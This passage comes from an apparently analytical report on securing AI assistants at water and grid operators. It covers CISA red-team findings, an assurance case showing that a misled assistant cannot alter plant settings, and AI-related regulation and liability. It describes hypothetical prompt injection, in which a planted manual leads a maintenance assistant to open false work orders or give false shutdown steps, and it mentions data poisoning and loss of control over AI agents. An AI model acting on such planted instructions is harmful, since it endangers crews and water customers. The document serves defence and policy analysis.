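The water utility passed the detection part of the test, but the red team gained full control of both organisations' office networks. In the utility's cloud, the team reactivated a disabled account that owned an application with permission to read and send every employee's email. The team could then open all the mailboxes from the public internet. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, attributes the utility's quick response to knowing what normal activity looked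 like and letting staff act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. It adds that detecting an intruder on the office network does not automatically protect cloud accounts.

Mapping the government organisation's controls would have recorded that it monitored its network, and an audit could have confirmed that the detection software was running. The test showed that thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and that analysts had no written procedure for passing on a doubtful alert. A thorough audit might have found the default password or the readable file, but it could hardly have measured how quickly somebody would isolate a workstation.

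The exercises did not assess AI applications, so they cannot show how often an assistant would follow a planted instruction. However, neither organisation had extended its conditional sign-in rules from people to the accounts that software uses. The maintenance assistant has such an account, so the utility should check whether its conditional sign-in rules cover it. An intruder with full control of the office network might not need hidden instructions, because he could probably replace manuals in the archive directly.

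Two volunteers cannot represent their sectors, though earlier tests had similar results. CISA (2023) tested a large infrastructure organisation with a "mature cyber posture" and reported that it never detected the testers, even when they tried to provoke a response. In another assessment, CISA (2024) compromised an operator's screen for plant equipment, so attackers moving from office computers to a plant are a realistic concern.

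Test results also go out of date. An executive quoted in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* notes that organisations add applications and people change roles, while accounts used by software stay in place for years. The utility should repeat the test after major changes as well as on a fixed date.

### An assurance case for the one-way export

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for each step, so a reader can see which step fails when something changes. Safety engineers have long written these cases for railways, nuclear plants and offshore platforms.

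The water utility might claim that a misled assistant cannot alter plant settings. This means that even if an attacker chooses every word the model produces, only a person can change the values and commands in the controllers, such as a pump speed or a chlorine dose.

The argument does not depend on how well the model resists attack, because it assumes the worst about the model. The model's output could reach a controller through one of the application's tools, through another system that acts on work orders, or over the network, so the utility has to close all three routes.

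| Step in the argument | Evidence | Change that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The application can only open work orders | Developers replace the model with a script that requests every other action, and the application refuses each one | A new tool, or wider permissions for the application's account |
| Work orders reach people, not controllers | An engineer follows test orders through the maintenance system and finds no automatic link to the plant | A scheduling module that stops a pump when someone opens an order |
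| The assistant's server has no network path into the plant | Testers who control the server fail to reach a test device on the plant side, and a site inspection finds no unrecorded connections | A two-way link, or a supplier's modem that the server can reach |

If developers replace the model with a script, they can test the tools without having to persuade a model to misbehave, and they can repeat the test after every change to the application. Giving testers control of the whole server goes further than the claim requires, since a misled model controls only its own output. It is still worthwhile, because an attacker might use that output to exploit a flaw in the application.

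The site inspection matters because network diagrams can be wrong, so someone has to open the cabinets and check the equipment. In July 2026 attackers changed passwords and network addresses on controllers at US water utilities, which led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for long periods. CISA warned that the attackers were also targeting cellular modems that operators, suppliers or installers may not have documented, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*.

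The case remains valid when the provider replaces the model. But a claim that the assistant never gives a false shutdown step would need new evidence after every model update, and probably after every large batch of documents. Grid-Guard, the imagined power company whose agent sends control signals, could not make the utility's claim. It would instead have to claim that its checker blocks every unsafe signal, and the evidence for that would become outdated as the grid changed.

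The utility's weakest step is likely the one about work orders, because the person who buys a scheduling module may never have heard of the assistant. The utility could use its change-request form to ask whether the change affects any step in the case, and name an engineer to check the answers.

The claim does not cover a technician who enters a wrong setting on the assistant's advice. The utility needs a separate case for that danger, including evidence of how often people reject bad advice.

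### Voluntary guidance and binding duties

Most guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary but can still have legal consequences. Mondaq's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning For US Critical Infrastructure* explains that although a CISA advisory creates no new obligations, it may influence how regulators and auditors judge whether an organisation took known risks seriously.

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published an early voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of its advisory boards, including the AI board that had helped develop the framework. An operator can still use the framework's list of roles when drafting a contract, but should not treat it as current policy.

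The laws and rules below create binding duties, or will do so once they take effect.

| Law or rule | Standing in late 2026 | Main relevance to hosted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | In force | Risk management program, and incident reports within 12 or 72 hours depending on severity |
| EU AI Act | Duties for safety components of critical infrastructure due on 2 December 2027 | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight |
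| EU NIS2 Directive | In force, and applied through national laws | Security measures that cover suppliers, and an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament in late November | Would regulate data centres and critical suppliers, and collect information on some AI incidents |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Passed in 2022, with its final rule unfinished in late September | Reports within 72 hours of a major incident and 24 hours of a ransom payment |
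| North American grid standards | In force | Audited controls on systems that can affect the high-voltage grid |

Under rules made in 2023, an Australian operator can base its program on any of several listed cybersecurity frameworks or an equivalent. None of the listed frameworks was specific to generative AI. The utility's board must approve an annual report on the program, but the utility could probably comply without testing the assistant against a planted manual.

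The EU AI Act is specific to AI but covers fewer uses. In critical infrastructure, its high-risk category covers safety components, which protect people, property or the infrastructure itself. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. An assistant that finds manuals would probably not qualify, but one that declared a pump safe to work on might. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them resistant to attacks such as data poisoning. For critical infrastructure, though, suppliers assess their own compliance and don't need outside approval, so this legal duty can produce weaker evidence than a voluntary test by independent attackers.

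### A border around machines that move

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid standards. Mondaq notes that they are mandatory, routinely audited and backed by penalties. They apply to devices whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. Operators must place many of these devices inside an "electronic security perimeter", a defined network border with controls at every point of entry.

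A requirement to define a security border suits a control room, where the operator knows which machines it owns and who can enter the building. A cloud provider moves work among shared machines and does not give each customer a list of everyone who can enter the building. An operator using the cloud would therefore struggle to show an auditor where its border was on any particular day.

Since 2024, revised standards have allowed grid operators to keep protected information in the cloud if they control access to it. The standards may therefore permit a cloud-hosted assistant that searches network diagrams. Running Grid-Guard's agent in a cloud would be much harder, because its signals could affect generators within seconds. NERC opened a project on cloud services in 2023, which suggests that it also regards the existing rules as poorly suited to them.

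### Unfinished rules in Washington and London

US incident reporting shows how long a mandate can take to finalize. Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to write the final CIRCIA rule. CISA moved the date to May 2026, and an earlier version provoked a backlash from industry, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that CISA held more public meetings in June, more than two years after it proposed the rule. CISA then aimed for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

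The UK already regulates water companies and cloud services under rules from 2018. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill would extend regulation to data centres above a certain size, even if a foreign company runs them. On 19 October 2026, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

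Miller reports that the amendment lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. If a planted manual led the assistant to open ten false work orders, and crews left a failing pump to attend to them, a regulator might call this a loss of control or an ordinary cyber attack. If a dispatcher cancelled all ten orders, it would be a near miss, which Miller says operators would report voluntarily, if at all.

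The government announced on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A report of the ten cancelled orders would help other utilities that downloaded the same manual, so there should be a simple form for reporting near misses of this kind.

### Should governments require more?

Operators don't suffer all the harm from their security failures. A water utility pays for a security test, but if it skips the test and an attacker gets in, its customers have to boil their water. Agencies have also warned for years about exposed controllers and default passwords, but following their advice is voluntary. In July 2026 attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. An executive quoted by MeriTalk thought these two weaknesses "may have been enough" to let the attackers in,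 though investigators had not confirmed this.

A reporting law can also reveal patterns that no single operator could see. The proposed US rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. If five utilities reported false work orders from the same supplier's manual, CISA could warn other utilities.

The main objection is that small operators may lack the staff to comply. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes rural water utilities as among the most vulnerable infrastructure operators in the US. A fine would not give such a utility a security engineer, so its manager might reasonably buy a mapping that satisfies the auditor and leave the default passwords in place.

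Laws also change more slowly than AI. The UK Bill has been in development for more than five years, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), and a House of Lords committee still considers its scope limited. A law that had prescribed the best AI defences of five years ago would require very little that is useful today. Legal duties can overlap too. Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that serve its already regulated cloud services, because it could otherwise have to meet two sets of rules for the same buildings.

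Some of the overlap comes from having several regulators. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives the number as twelve. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government has rejected that model, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A single office could build more expertise in AI, but it would know less about equipment such as pumps than a water regulator does.

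These objections apply most strongly to laws that prescribe particular techniques. Duties to report incidents, test defences and maintain a manual fallback would not become obsolete when the next model is released. Governments should probably start with those duties and pay for small operators to carry them out. In December 2026 the UK announced plans to ban ransom payments by infrastructure operators, together with £90 million to support small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware attacks*. Such a ban makes a tested fallback more important, because operators can no longer pay a ransom to try to recover their systems.

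### Who answers for a model the operator cannot inspect?

Under Australian law, a water utility remains responsible for its network no matter who runs the AI model, so it has to limit the harm a bad answer from the model can cause.

The EU's AI Act gives the operator more help. A utility that builds a high-risk AI system and puts it into service under its own name takes on the provider's duties, and companies that supply parts of the system generally have to agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to those who build on them, but this does not let the utility inspect the model itself. The Act's duties for high-risk systems would not apply to an ordinary tool for searching manuals.

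NIS2 regulates cloud providers directly as well as operators. The UK Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers. One of the government's examples, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, is suppliers of chemicals to water companies. An AI provider might qualify if the water supply depended on its model, but probably not if it supplied a maintenance assistant that crews could manage without.

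Governments may also inspect AI companies themselves. In the commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the October amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later, Miller described a narrower power to gather information after an incident. Even the narrower power would let a government ask questions that a provider could ignore if a utility with 300 staff asked them.

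Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. The government resisted the idea, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". If ministers gained such a power, it could create new risks for operators and would give them another reason to practise working without AI.

Each duty should fall on the party that can carry it out. The provider should keep customers' data apart, give notice before it changes a model and report breaches promptly. The utility should control what the assistant can reach, decide what crews may do on its advice and keep the fallback working. A regulator could examine a widely used provider once and share the findings with every utility that depends on it, which would be cheaper than hundreds of questionnaires.

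Until a law requires the provider to give notice of model changes, the utility has to negotiate for it. If the provider refuses, the utility should rely only on claims that remain true when an attacker controls the model's output.
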